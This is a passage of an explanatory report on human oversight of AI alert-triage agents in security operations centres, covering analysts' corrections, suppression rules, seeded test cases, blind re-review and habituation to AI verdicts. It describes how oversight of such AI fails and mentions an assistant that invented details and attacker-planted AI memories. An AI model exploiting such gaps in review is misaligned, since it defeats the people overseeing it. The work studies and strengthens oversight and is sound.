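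The NCSC similarly advises organizations to regularly reassess whether an agent's autonomy still fits the risk they accept, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. The NCSC published this interim advice in August 2026, and formal guidance will replace it.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

All of the guidance above is voluntary. The EU's AI Act is binding, and its Article 14 covers human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

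- remain aware of automation bias, which the article describes as a possible tendency to rely or over-rely on the system's output
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

These duties correspond closely to the four override functions. The duty on automation bias is weaker, because awareness alone may not help much. The analysts in Microsoft's trial knew the agent's error rate and still missed many attacks.

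The high-risk rules do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law has moved them to December 2, 2027, for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products such as machinery.

Even then, ordinary SOC tools will mostly fall outside Article 14. Annex III includes safety components of critical infrastructure, such as electricity supply and critical digital infrastructure, but according to Recital 55, components intended solely for cybersecurity don't count as safety components. A tool that triages alerts or isolates laptops is therefore not high-risk merely because a power company uses it.

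Annex III also covers AI that employers use to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behavior. A product that scores employees as possible insider threats could fall into this category, especially if managers use the scores in decisions about staff.

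## Returning analysts' corrections to the AI

An analyst's override changes the decision on that alert, but the AI may make the same mistake the next day. *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*, a February 2026 workshop paper by Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou, describes a typical correction. A detection rule had reported a possible SQL injection, an attack that hides database commands in a web request. The AI assistant relied on the rule's name and the source's poor reputation, called the alert malicious and recommended isolating the machine. An analyst told it to check the traffic. The request was for an image whose file name contained "Reverse(1)", which resembles a database command, and the assistant changed its verdict to a likely false alarm.

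The assistant could not yet learn from past tickets, so a similar file name could mislead it again. To prevent that, a SOC needs to record the correction and decide how widely to apply it.

### The hand-back record

The table shows what the record should contain, using the image request as the example.

| Field | What it records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Disposition | The AI's verdict and the final decision | Malicious, changed to benign |
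| Verdict seen first | Whether the analyst saw the AI's verdict before judging | Yes |
| Reason | What the AI got wrong | It trusted the rule's name without reading the request |
| Deciding evidence | A link to the record that settled the matter | The request in the network log |
| Scope | This alert, this machine, this detection rule, or everywhere | This alert |

Software can fill in the first two fields. The analyst's reason for the correction matters because "benign" could mean that the AI misread the traffic or that the activity was an authorized test, and each requires a different change. The scope should be "this alert" unless the analyst deliberately widens it.

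Microsoft has built something close to this record for its triage agent, though only for email alerts. An analyst who changes a classification writes a reason, which the software normally keeps only for auditing. If the analyst also chooses to teach the agent, the software turns the reason into a "lesson" and shows a preview before saving it to the agent's memory. A feedback page then lists the old and new classifications, the analyst's words, the lesson, its author and date, and whether it is in use. The page doesn't list an expiry date or whether the analyst saw the agent's verdict first.

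The software also won't save a lesson that conflicts with an earlier one. This prevents contradictory instructions, but it favors whichever lesson came first. If the old lesson is wrong, an administrator has to reject it before an analyst can teach the agent the opposite.

### Four changes from one correction

A SOC could use the correction about the image file in four ways:

| Change | What it might be here | What it affects | Main risk |
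|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt or memory | "Read the request before calling an injection alert malicious" | Later alerts that the AI treats as similar | The AI applies the lesson too widely |
| Suppression rule | Close injection alerts automatically if the request is for an image | Every matching alert, possibly before the AI sees it | An attacker disguises an attack as an image request |
| Training label | Mark this alert benign in the next round of training | Hard to predict | The model learns that the sender was harmless, not the file name |
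| Detection rule | Ignore the command when it appears only in a file name | Every web request from then on | An attack that uses the file name raises no alert |

A change to the assistant's prompt or memory is the easiest to read and remove. Analysts can edit the assistant's published prompt from the chat window. It instructs the AI to inspect web requests and avoid relying too much on VirusTotal "to identify false positives". That would have helped with the image request, but the wording directs the AI to look for false alarms, and a clean VirusTotal scan can be just as misleading, as 3CX found.

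Microsoft advises analysts to write specific feedback, but even precisely worded feedback can apply to thousands of emails. One of Microsoft's examples of good feedback treats any email whose subject line requests a billing transaction as phishing.

An AI could also pick up a false lesson from text that an attacker wrote. Microsoft's *Guarding AI memory* (2026) describes a safeguard in the company's office assistant, M365 Copilot. Copilot logs each memory update where SOC analysts can search for it, with the goal of tracing a memory from its source to its effect on later answers. A triage AI's memories need to be traceable in the same way.

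**Suppression rule.** Ndichu and colleagues report that overloaded analysts resort to blanket suppression rules, which leave blind spots that attackers can exploit. The AI can't cover these blind spots if the suppressed alerts never reach it. Microsoft's agent, for example, doesn't triage alerts that a tuning rule has already resolved.

**Training label.** This is the hardest change to undo, because deleting a bad label has no effect until the SOC retrains the model.

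Narrowing a detection rule stops it from raising some alerts, so checking a sample of closed alerts can't reveal whether the change was a mistake. The noisiest rules, which are the most tempting to narrow, may also be the most useful. *Ruling the Rules*, a study of rules that produced more than 62 million alerts, found that 0.5% of the rules accounted for over 80% of the alerts and incidents.

The best change depends on the cause of the error. With the image request, the detection rule matched text in the wrong place, so the rule's author should fix and test it. In *Alert Alchemy*, Vermeer, Kadenko and colleagues (2023) recommend a defined feedback loop between the people who handle alerts and the people who write the rules.

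### Labels that repeat the AI's errors

Most reviews end in agreement, and agreements become labels too. If the analyst saw the AI's verdict first, the label may repeat the AI's mistake. At the rate in Microsoft's phishing trial, analysts would confirm the AI's verdict on 46 of every 100 attacks it had wrongly judged benign.

If the SOC trains the next version on those labels, it teaches the AI that 46 attacks were harmless. The new version may then be more confident that similar attacks are harmless, and more analysts could agree with it as a result. Albanese and colleagues warn about feedback loops that reinforce incorrect reasoning, and add that an AI could amplify analysts' biases in the same way.

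Auto-closed alerts cause the opposite problem because they return no human label. The table follows 10,000 benign verdicts in a hypothetical SOC that closes 8,000 automatically and sends the 2,000 most doubtful to analysts, who see the verdicts. In this example, a verdict counts as correct unless someone has recorded an error, and further investigation clears any harmless alert that an analyst wrongly escalates.

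| Benign verdicts | Number | Actually attacks | Errors recorded | Measured accuracy | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-closed | 8,000 | 100 | 0 | 100% | 98.8% |
| Reviewed | 2,000 | 100 | 54 | 97.3% | 95.0% |
| Total | 10,000 | 200 | 54 | 99.5% | 98.0% |

The gap in accuracy looks small only because most alerts are harmless. Suppose the AI also correctly flagged 300 attacks. The SOC would calculate that the AI catches 300 of 354 attacks, or 85%, when it really catches 300 of 500, or 60%.

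The auto-closed alerts have a perfect score because nobody checked them. A manager could mistake that score for a reason to close more alerts automatically. If the SOC auto-closed all 10,000 alerts, measured accuracy would rise to 100%, and all 200 attacks would go unnoticed.

### Getting better labels

Reliable labels are scarce. *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2026) cites a survey that identifies sparse labels and delayed analyst feedback as central problems for triage in working SOCs.

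A security team can measure and train the AI using only blind labels, which are judgments that analysts made before seeing the AI's verdict. If analysts can change their answer after seeing the verdict, the first answer is the blind label. Analysts also make mistakes when they don't see a verdict, so a senior analyst should settle disagreements between the blind label and the AI.

Analysts also need to judge a random sample of auto-closed alerts. If they checked only the closures that looked suspicious, they would tend to miss the most convincing errors.

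After confirming an attack, the SOC should look for earlier alerts about the same machines, accounts and addresses, and correct their labels. It should also keep the old labels so it can trace which lesson or suppression rule contributed to the mistake. This can correct many labels at once, since a single break-in can set off more than a thousand alerts, as it did at NCSA. But those alerts describe only one attack, and a model that treats them as separate examples may learn little about other attacks. Relabeling also helps only with attacks that somebody eventually discovers.

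### An administrator's script and a stolen password

A correct disposition can lead to a dangerous suppression rule. Suppose that every Sunday at 22:00 an administrator runs a script that logs in to 40 servers from a management server and checks their disk space. A detection rule for remote commands on many machines raises an alert, and the AI classifies it as malicious. The analyst phones the administrator, who confirms that the script is genuine, so the analyst marks the alert benign and clicks "Suppress similar alerts".

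The software saves a suppression that covers this detection rule and this administrator's account, on any machine, with no end date. Five months later, an attacker steals the administrator's password. At 03:00 on a Wednesday, the attacker uses a receptionist's laptop to run commands on 200 servers. The detection rule raises an alert, but the suppression closes it because the account matches. The alert reaches neither the AI nor an analyst, and the SOC learns of the attack when the servers stop working.

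Four safeguards could have prevented this:

| Safeguard | What the SOC should have set | Effect on the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | This exact script, from the management server to the 40 listed servers, on Sundays between 22:00 and 23:00 | The machine, time and targets don't match, so the alert reaches the queue |
| Expiry date | 90 days | The suppression ends two months before the attack, unless someone renews it |
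| Owner | A named analyst who must approve any renewal | The owner has a chance to notice that it covers every machine |
| Replay | A test against recorded attacks before the suppression takes effect | If the recordings include a stolen administrator account, the test shows that the suppression would hide it |

The narrow scope gives the most protection, because the other safeguards depend on someone paying attention or on having the right recordings. The software can identify the exact script by its hash, a digital fingerprint that changes whenever the file does. But if the script reads its commands from a separate file, an attacker on the management server could change that file without changing the script's hash. The software should therefore keep a record of suppressed alerts and include them in the random samples.

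If each alert takes ten minutes to review, analysts would spend about two hours every 90 days on alerts from a weekly script, so a five-minute renewal of the suppression is worthwhile. Without an expiry date, the suppression would probably stay in place indefinitely. *Ruling the Rules* found that most detection rules never change and that, apart from occasional purges, SOCs delete only a few.

Corrections that make the AI close more alerts need stricter checks than those that make it escalate more. AIDA, the triage system by Tsegai and colleagues, already applies this principle to individual verdicts. A SOC could apply corrections that make the AI escalate more immediately, but require a replay test and a second person's approval for those that make it close more.

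### Learning with a replay test

Chen, Long and Wang (2026), in *REFINE*, built a replay test into the way an AI learns from analysts' dispositions. For each type of alert, their system works as follows:

1. A language model studies 100 past alerts and the analysts' decisions, then writes a set of triage instructions.
2. It tries the instructions on small batches of those alerts and revises them, giving priority to missed threats.
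3. Software accepts a version only if it flags every one of the 100 alerts that analysts had escalated. If several versions pass, it chooses the most accurate.
4. If none passes, analysts continue to triage these alerts themselves.

The design also includes post-deployment checks on a sample of auto-closed alerts. If a check finds a missed threat, the system writes new instructions.

Chen and colleagues tested REFINE on four types of alert from a large company's SOC. It found instructions that passed the replay test for all four. On later alerts, the instructions still caught every threat in three of the types but only 81% in the fourth, missing about 12 of 60. The same model caught 77% of those 60 without any learned instructions, so the learning helped only a little. Two rival methods that optimized for accuracy without requiring every threat to be caught did much worse, at 49% and 58%.

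The replay test has other weaknesses. For two of the alert types, the 100 past alerts included only eight or nine threats. With eight threats, instructions that miss 31% of threats would still pass about 5% of the time (0.69⁸ ≈ 0.05), and trying many versions makes it more likely that one passes by chance. The test also relies on analysts' dispositions, so an attack that an analyst wrongly closed counts as harmless. Adding attacks that the SOC has confirmed independently would help with both problems.

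Each time REFINE updates its instructions, it rebuilds them from recent alerts instead of adding more rules. Chen and colleagues argue that old cases can become misleading, for example when an address that once required escalation is now blocked at the edge of the network. A rival method that kept adding rules produced instructions 3 to 12 times as long, which are harder for people to check. But recent alerts may contain no examples of a rare attack. A SOC can rebuild the AI's instructions from recent alerts and still keep older confirmed attacks in the replay test. It can then remove an attack from the test only after an analyst decides it no longer matters.

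### What analysts know but haven't written down

Analysts can't always explain why they made a correction, because much of what they know comes from experience. To capture this knowledge, Albanese and colleagues propose keeping transcripts of analysts' conversations with the AI and having a researcher trained in anthropology work in the SOC and take notes on what the transcripts leave out. Analysts wouldn't have to do any extra work to teach the AI. Before the AI learns from a transcript, the researcher would remove exchanges that contain factual errors or misleading reasoning.

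Their case study tested only a small part of this plan. Researchers worked as entry-level analysts in a university SOC, built an AI assistant based on what they learned, and tried it on ten tickets. The assistant found relevant threat information for eight. For the other two, it invented details such as addresses or domain names and looked them up with its tools, producing incorrect reports. The researchers could see this because the system logged every tool call. The prototype doesn't yet learn from feedback, so the study can't show whether analysts' corrections improve it. For future tests, Albanese and colleagues suggest comparing how many exchanges an analyst needs to get useful information before and after an update.

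The workshop paper by Banstola and colleagues describes a similar assistant and shares three authors with the case study, so it isn't independent evidence. Two researchers working as entry-level analysts handled eight tickets, each once by hand and once with the assistant. The paper reports that the assistant cut handling time by about 40% on average, though the published times add up to a 36% reduction. The researchers had built the assistant and already knew each ticket the second time they handled it.

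The AI can miss what an analyst learns while handling a ticket. One ticket contained network data that basic decoding tools couldn't read. The researcher had to work out how to decode it, so the ticket took 15 minutes with the assistant. Handling it again by hand took only 10, because the researcher already knew what to do. The assistant had no way to keep that knowledge. A hand-back record linking to the decoding method would have saved it for the AI and other analysts.

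Few SOCs employ an anthropologist, although Albanese and colleagues say part-time or short visits are enough. A senior analyst could do a simpler version of the anthropologist's work by watching colleagues work through some of their disagreements with the AI and writing down any checks missing from the SOC's procedures.

### Showing analysts what their corrections changed

Writing a correction takes an analyst's time, while the benefit comes later and often goes to a colleague. If the AI repeats the mistake a week later, the analyst can't tell whether someone rejected the correction, it is still waiting for approval, or the AI failed to apply it. Analysts then have little reason to keep writing corrections. This is an inference, since neither field study measured how often analysts gave feedback or why they stopped. If the busiest analysts stop first, the AI will learn from an unrepresentative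 group.

Microsoft lets authorized users see whether a lesson is in use. But the performance measures it lists for the agent, which include daily activity, average triage time and computing use, don't show whether a lesson improved any verdicts.

A SOC should tell the analyst right away how the software interpreted the correction, how widely it will apply and which past verdicts it would have changed. If someone rejects the correction, the analyst should get the reason. When a later verdict relies on the correction, the handoff note should link to it so that the next analyst can question it. The author should also get an occasional update, such as:

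"Your May 4 correction about the disk-space script has applied to 11 alerts and changed the AI's verdict on all of them. Analysts checked three of the alerts in a blind review and found no errors. The correction expires on August 2."

Ordinary software, not the language model, should produce these updates from the logs. The updates must include bad news too. If a correction helped to hide an attack, its author and whoever approved its scope need to know. Managers shouldn't set targets for the number of corrections, since analysts could meet them by correcting trivial details.

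## Measuring whether review is genuine

Suppose an AI is right on 990 of 1,000 benign verdicts. The table compares three analysts who each review all of them.

| Analyst | Agreement with the AI | Wrong verdicts accepted | Right verdicts rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything unread | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Checks carefully, catching eight of the ten errors and wrongly rejecting ten correct verdicts | 98.2% | 20% | 1% |
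| Rejects 18 verdicts at random | 98.2% | About 98% | About 2% |

All three analysts almost always agree with the AI, and the careful analyst has the same agreement rate as the one who rejects verdicts at random. The agreement rate mostly reflects how often the AI is right, so a SOC needs the last two columns to find out whether analysts are checking its verdicts.

### The two error rates

acceptance of wrong verdicts = wrong verdicts that analysts accept ÷ all wrong verdicts they review

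rejection of right verdicts = right verdicts that analysts reject ÷ all right verdicts they review

A high first rate is a sign of rubber-stamping, and a high second rate is a sign of under-use. A SOC should calculate both rates separately for benign and malicious verdicts, because analysts may treat the two kinds of verdict very differently.

A team can estimate the second rate, the share of correct verdicts that analysts reject, from ordinary work with fairly little extra work. Analysts reject few verdicts, so a senior analyst can re-examine every rejection. If analysts reject 60 of the 1,000 benign verdicts and the senior analyst finds that 52 of those alerts were harmless, the team rejected about 5% of the correct verdicts (52 of 990). In practice, the team won't know that exactly 990 verdicts were correct, but when errors are this rare, the uncertainty barely affects the estimate.

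The SOC can't measure the first rate from ordinary work, because nobody knows which of the accepted verdicts were wrong. It has to plant some errors using seeded cases, which are test alerts with known answers, placed in the queue to see whether the reviewer catches the AI's mistake.

The result also needs a comparison, because analysts miss some attacks even without AI, as the control group did in Microsoft's phishing trial. A SOC can show each seeded case to some analysts with the wrong AI verdict and to others with no verdict. The difference between the two groups' miss rates measures the effect of the verdict, and the second group's miss rate shows how hard the case is.

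### Building and withdrawing seeded cases

The procedure has six steps:

1. Collect errors. The AI's own past mistakes are the best source, because invented ones may be easier or harder to catch. If there are too few, the SOC can replay recorded attacks or run harmless versions of them on spare machines.
2. Write the wrong verdict. Following Bono's method, a SOC can adapt the handoff note from a similar harmless alert, as long as the logs contain the evidence that proves the verdict wrong.
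3. Check that the case is solvable. Two senior analysts judge it without the verdict, and the SOC drops or repairs any case that either gets wrong.
4. Check that it looks real. A colleague tries to pick out ten seeded cases from a batch of 100 alerts. If the colleague does much better than chance, something is giving the cases away.
5. Insert the cases at random times, with an identifier that analysts can't see.
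6. Withdraw each case after the decision, record the result, and retire the case once it has become familiar.

Making the test cases realistic takes the most work. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the Houston Forensic Science Center, a crime laboratory, gives its analysts mock cases disguised as police work. Staff first studied the packaging, offense types and wording of real requests. They then bought blood samples with known alcohol levels, fired bullets from the laboratory's own guns, and invented suspects with plausible names and addresses. A quality division runs the program. It is separate from the laboratory sections and reports to senior management.

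Between 2015 and 2018 the division submitted 973 mock cases, and analysts recognized 51 of them, or about 5%. The true figure may be higher if some analysts had suspicions and kept quiet. Unlike the laboratory's analysts, SOC analysts can search the logs for anything connected to an alert, so they can easily spot a fake computer with no history. Running the test on a real spare machine that has been in use for months avoids this problem.

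Mock cases must not leak into other systems. The Houston laboratory searches its mock fingerprints only in a local database, which keeps them out of the state and federal ones. In a SOC, the hidden identifier should stay attached to the case in the ticketing and response tools. When an analyst calls the case malicious, the software holds any resulting action and displays a notice that the case was a test. The response tools should also block any action that carries the identifier, in case the hold fails. An analyst might phone the machine's owner instead of using the software, so a duty manager needs a list of active mock cases and the authority to call off a test.

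If the analyst accepts the wrong verdict, the software closes the case and keeps it out of the AI's training labels and the SOC's performance figures. The SOC should never reverse the verdict on a live attack unless another analyst is already handling it. It should also pause the program during a major incident.

Managers should tell staff that the program exists, roughly how often test cases appear, who sees the results and what the results are for, but not which alerts are tests. People tend to do better on tests they recognize. Hundl and colleagues cite a 1977 study in which forensic laboratories made more errors of both kinds on disguised test samples than on ones they knew were tests. Staff also need a rule to treat every alert as real until the software withdraws it. Otherwise, someone could ignore an attack because they assume the alert is probably a test.

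### How many seeded cases are enough

Suppose a team accepts the AI's wrong verdict in 18 of 40 seeded cases, or 45%. The standard error of a proportion p from n cases is:

√(p × (1 − p) ÷ n) = √(0.45 × 0.55 ÷ 40) ≈ 0.079

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of roughly 15 percentage points either way. The Wilson method, which is more accurate for small samples, gives 31% to 60%. Even at the low end, the team would be missing nearly a third of the AI's errors, which is still a problem.

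Forty cases are too few to show whether a new review screen has helped. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 45% to 30%, the SOC would need about 160 cases before the change and 160 after it. This calculation assumes that the cases are independent. If ten analysts each judge the same four cases, their 40 answers provide less information than answers on 40 different cases would.

At a seeding rate of 1%, an analyst who reviews 200 verdicts a shift would see two seeded cases, so 20 shifts across the team would produce 40 results. Comparing individual analysts takes far longer, as airports have found.

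### Evidence from airport screening

Airports have used a similar method for decades. Software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag, usually for 1–4% of bags, and records whether the screener notices. When a screener flags one of these added images, the software immediately identifies it as fake and removes it. The screener must then inspect the bag again because it could also contain a real threat.

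*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, is the largest test of whether the scores reflect how well screeners detect real prohibited items. They analyzed about 1.2 million false threats shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. They compared the scores with nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items past the same screeners. Screeners who found more of the false threats also did better in the covert tests, with the odds of passing rising by almost half for each standard deviation increase in score.

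Comparing individuals takes a lot of data. Reliability is the share of the variation in people's scores that is due to real differences between them rather than chance. Buser and colleagues needed about 100 false threats per screener for a reliability of 0.7, which is adequate for a first indication. For decisions that affect someone's job, they recommend at least 0.8, which took an average of 214. At two seeded cases a shift, a SOC analyst would need over 100 shifts to see that many. The exact figure would differ in a SOC, but a ranking based on five cases per analyst would mostly reflect chance.

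The airport evidence has several limits:

- Screeners found 79% of the items in covert tests, a lower share than for the false threats. A score of 90% on planted cases therefore doesn't mean that someone catches 90% of real threats.
- Scores rose over the four years until most screeners were close to the maximum, which made them hard to tell apart. They may have improved, or they may have learned to recognize the images, since the airport had to replace only about a tenth of them each year.
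- The system recorded no usable false-alarm rate, so a screener who flagged more bags of every kind would have scored better without being any better at spotting threats.
- The screeners had no AI verdict to accept or reject. The study supports planting known threats as a test of detection, but it doesn't show how well planted errors measure rubber-stamping.

Some false threats also look artificial. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (2025), Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger had 83 screeners search 600 such images. In about one image in six, the threat lay at an odd angle to the other items, which made it easier to find. The overall effect was small. Without these flaws, the airport's miss rate would have been an estimated 12.8% instead of 11.7%. Flaws were much more common among loose items in a tray than inside bags, and Riz à Porta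 and colleagues recommend adding threats to moderately cluttered bags. A SOC could similarly place its test cases on machines with plenty of ordinary activity.

### Seeded cases change what they measure

People are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare, so planting extra ones can make them more watchful. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested this with students who searched for a letter T among similar shapes. A T appeared in 10% of ordinary trials. When the researchers mixed in 50 trials that always contained a T, and told students afterwards where it was, the students found more of the Ts in the ordinary trials, with no increase in false alarms.

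In the next experiment, students searched for both a T and an O. When the extra trials contained only one of the letters, detection of the other didn't improve. Searching for letters is very different from reviewing security logs, but the result suggests a risk for a SOC that plants only phishing emails. Its analysts might get better at catching phishing but no better at noticing stolen passwords, even as their overall score improves.

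The program should therefore cover every important type of attack. The SOC should also treat its measured acceptance rate as the rate for a team that receives seeded cases. If the program stops, analysts may become less watchful, and the SOC will have no way to detect the change.

### Blind re-review of closed alerts

Seeded cases measure the reviewers. To estimate how many attacks the AI and the analysts miss together, a SOC has to re-examine alerts that it has already closed:

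1. List every alert closed as benign that week, and record separately whether the AI closed it alone, an analyst accepted the verdict, or a suppression rule removed it.
2. Let software draw a random sample from each group, so that nobody can avoid an awkward case.
3. Remove the AI's verdict, the earlier disposition and the first analyst's notes. Mix the alerts into an ordinary queue so that the second analyst doesn't know which ones are re-reviews.
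4. If the second analyst calls an alert malicious, have a senior analyst settle it with any evidence that has arrived since.
5. Open an incident for each confirmed attack and count it as a miss.

The Houston laboratory uses a version of the third step, called blind verification, for some firearms cases. The second examiner, who can normally see the first examiner's notes and conclusions, works without them, and the two discuss their results only after a manager has recorded both.

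If the re-review finds no misses, the SOC can work out the highest plausible miss rate in the same way as for an AI that catches ten attacks in a row. For n alerts, the 95% upper bound is given by:

(1 − bound)ⁿ = 0.05, so bound ≈ 3 ÷ n

For 300 alerts, the bound is about 1%. A SOC that closes 5,000 alerts a week could find no misses in a sample of 300 and still be missing 50 attack alerts a week. Lowering the bound to 0.1%, or five a week, takes a sample of about 3,000 with no misses. The SOC could reach that by reviewing 300 alerts a week for ten weeks, if the miss rate stays the same.

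The formula assumes that the second analyst never misses an attack. If the analyst catches only 83%, as the control group did in Microsoft's trial, the bound for 300 alerts rises to 1.2%, or 60 a week.

At the control group's false alarm rate of 35%, 300 blind reviews would also produce about 105 false alarms for the senior analyst to settle. A SOC that counted every disagreement as a missed attack would therefore badly overestimate its miss rate.

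### Targeted sampling for rare attacks

Suppose 5,000 closed alerts include ten missed attacks. A random sample of 300 would contain 0.6 of them on average, so in most weeks it would contain none.

A SOC can find more by sampling heavily where misses are likely, such as alerts that the AI closed after an empty search or without an important log. Suppose 500 of the 5,000 closures fit this description and contain eight of the ten missed attacks. The SOC reviews 200 of these and 100 of the other 4,500:

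| Group | Closed | Missed attacks | Reviewed | Attacks expected in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher risk | 500 | 8 | 200 | 3.2 |
| Everything else | 4,500 | 2 | 100 | 0.04 |

With the same 300 reviews, the SOC now finds about five times as many attacks. But it must scale up the results for each group separately, because applying the combined rate to all closures would overestimate the total. Three attacks in 300 reviews would give an estimate of 50 among the 5,000 closures, when there are only ten. Three attacks in 200 higher-risk reviews give an estimate of 7.5 among the 500 higher-risk closures.

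The method provides little information about the other group. If a sample of 100 from that group contains no missed attacks, the upper bound is still 3%, or 135 missed attacks among the 4,500. A SOC needs targeted sampling to find attacks and enough random sampling to check whether it is targeting the right group.

### Three analysts, one queue

Re-review also treats the second analyst's answer as correct, though it may not be. *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* reports that three SOC analysts at an Indonesian telecommunications company separately judged the same 2,000 past alerts, without model scores or earlier verdicts, and escalated 62%, 17% and 24% of them.

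The analysts' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, averaged −0.02. Kappa is 1 when people agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. If a SOC gave 300 closed alerts to one of these analysts, the number of apparent misses could be about 52 or about 187, depending on the analyst.

The company's records don't show who was right, because the "correct" answers are verdicts its analysts had given earlier. Measured against those verdicts, the analyst who escalated the most alerts caught 99.9% of the threats, and the one who escalated the fewest caught 5%. Only 14% of the alerts the second analyst escalated were threats, although threats made up half the queue. Picking alerts at random would have done better, so this analyst may have had a different idea of what deserves escalation.

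The analysts may also have worked too fast for the comparison to be fair. The paper describes sessions of about 45 minutes, which would leave less than 1.4 seconds for each of 2,000 alerts. At that pace, the analysts must have judged many alerts by category instead of investigating them. Agreement was higher on two other sets that a model had selected, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.42, but those sets contained only a few dozen patterns of similar alerts.

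A SOC should have at least two people judge each re-reviewed alert independently, using a written definition of what counts as an attack. Gathering more evidence is a better way to settle disagreements than voting, because a call to the machine's owner may reveal something none of the reviewers knew. Including some cases with known answers in the sample shows how many attacks the re-reviewers miss.

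### Decision times, opened records and override rates

Seeded cases and re-reviews take time to build up, but the review software already records how long analysts take, what they open and how often they override the AI. These figures are useful as warning signs, but they don't measure diligence well.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | What analysts may do if it becomes a target |
|---|---|---|
| Very fast decisions | The deciding record is easy to read | Wait before clicking |
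| Evidence left unopened | The screen already shows what they need | Open each record and close it again |
| Fewer overrides on one shift | That shift gets different alerts | Reject a few verdicts before going home |
| An analyst who never overrides | The AI made no errors in that analyst's queue | Reject verdicts that are easy to defend rejecting |

In Microsoft's trial, analysts who saw the agent's verdicts missed far more of the wrongly labeled attacks than the control group did. Decision time would not have exposed this problem. The analysts who saw the verdicts took about 50 minutes to work through the whole queue and the control group took about 57, a difference that could easily be chance.

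An analyst can open a record without understanding it. Becker and colleagues tracked students' eyes in one of their letter searches. Without the extra trials, students missed 32% of the targets. The published averages imply that in nearly half of those misses, the student had looked directly at the target without recognizing it. A log of opened records would have recorded these as proper checks.

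Override rates vary a lot by chance. If a careful analyst overrides 2% of verdicts on average and reviews 200 in a shift, the chance of a shift with no overrides is about 2% (0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.018). A team that works 100 analyst shifts a week would see about two such shifts weekly even if every analyst were careful. Comparisons between shifts or analysts are fair only if the software distributes alerts at random or the SOC compares alerts of the same type.

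These signs are most useful for deciding where to look next. If the night shift rarely overrides the AI, the SOC can give that shift more seeded cases and re-review more of its closures. Managers should keep these signs, like speed and agreement rates, out of performance targets.

### What changes after months of use

Even a well-designed trial can mislead if it lasts only one session, because people's behavior changes as they get used to a tool. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026), by Wang and Baiocchi, reviews 274 randomized trials of algorithmic assistance, most of them in medicine. Only 51 of the trials dealt with these changes.

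The paper defines four effects, which a hypothetical SOC can illustrate. Suppose that in the sixth month of a trial, four groups of analysts catch these shares of attacks:

| Group | Attacks caught in month six |
|---|---|
| Never had the AI | 80% |
| Got the AI for the first time this month | 86% |
| Has had the AI for all six months | 74% |
| Had the AI for five months and lost it this month | 76% |

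- The immediate effect compares first-time users with people who never had the AI: 86 − 80 = +6 points.
- The habituation effect compares long-term users with first-time users: 74 − 86 = −12 points.
- The global effect compares long-term users with people who never had the AI, and is the sum of the other two: 74 − 80 = −6 points.
- The skilling effect compares people who have just lost the AI with people who never had it: 76 − 80 = −4 points, a loss of skill.

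A one-session trial can estimate only the AI's immediate effect, because everyone who uses the AI in the trial is new to it. In this case, the trial would show a benefit even though analysts who have used the AI for six months catch fewer attacks than those who never had it. The miss rate in Microsoft's trial could also rise or fall after months of use.

Overall accuracy can also hide habituation. In Wang and Baiocchi's model of growing automation bias, people become more likely to follow the AI each time they use it, whether or not it is right. The formulas imply that this raises average accuracy as long as the AI is right more than half the time. A SOC would see better results each month while its analysts caught fewer of the AI's mistakes, so it has to track the two error rates separately.

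Switching the AI on for a random half of each analyst's alerts doesn't solve the problem, because habits formed on the assisted alerts carry over to the others. Under the same model, a long trial of this kind would measure only half of the effect of repeated exposure. Wang and Baiocchi instead propose randomly assigning people to always have the AI, never have it, start at different times, or stop at different times.

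Few SOCs could run the full design. With monthly steps over six months, it needs 12 groups, and NCSA's SOC has only nine people. In the paper's simulations of automation bias, the design estimated the overall effect more accurately than the simpler trial only once it had between about 175 and 3,700 people, depending on how strongly past exposure affected them. The paper has no field data, and its model assumes that the AI stays the same and that colleagues don't influence one another, neither of which is likely in a SOC.

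Even a small SOC can give the AI to half the team three months before the other half, include seeded cases throughout, and compare new users with experienced ones in the same month. Occasional shifts without the AI would show whether analysts are losing skills. With a few analysts in each group, the results would be at most a warning sign, though still more informative than a single test at launch.

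### From results to design changes

| Pattern of results | Likely explanation | Design change |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts accept many wrong verdicts but catch the same attacks when they see no verdict | The verdict sways them | Have them judge first on higher-risk alerts |
| Analysts miss the same attacks with or without the verdict | They lack evidence or knowledge | Put the deciding record in the handoff note, train analysts on that type of attack, or send it to a specialist |
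| Analysts accept few wrong verdicts but reject many right ones | Under-use | Publish error rates by alert type and make the evidence quicker to check |
| Both error rates are high | Analysts can't tell right verdicts from wrong ones | Improve the evidence before adding friction or more reviews |
| Both error rates are low, and re-review finds few misses | Review is working | Keep the design, and count the result towards any decision to give the AI more autonomy |
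| Analysts catch most seeded cases, but re-review finds many missed attacks | The cases are too easy, too familiar or of the wrong type | Build new cases from the attacks that re-review found |
| Misses are concentrated in one type of auto-closed alert | The AI is unreliable on that type | Stop auto-closure for it until the AI passes new tests |
| Re-reviewers disagree with one another | The SOC has no shared definition of an attack | Write one, and settle disputes with more evidence |
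| Acceptance of wrong verdicts rises month after month | Habituation | Give each analyst fewer routine verdicts to review, and vary the seeded cases |
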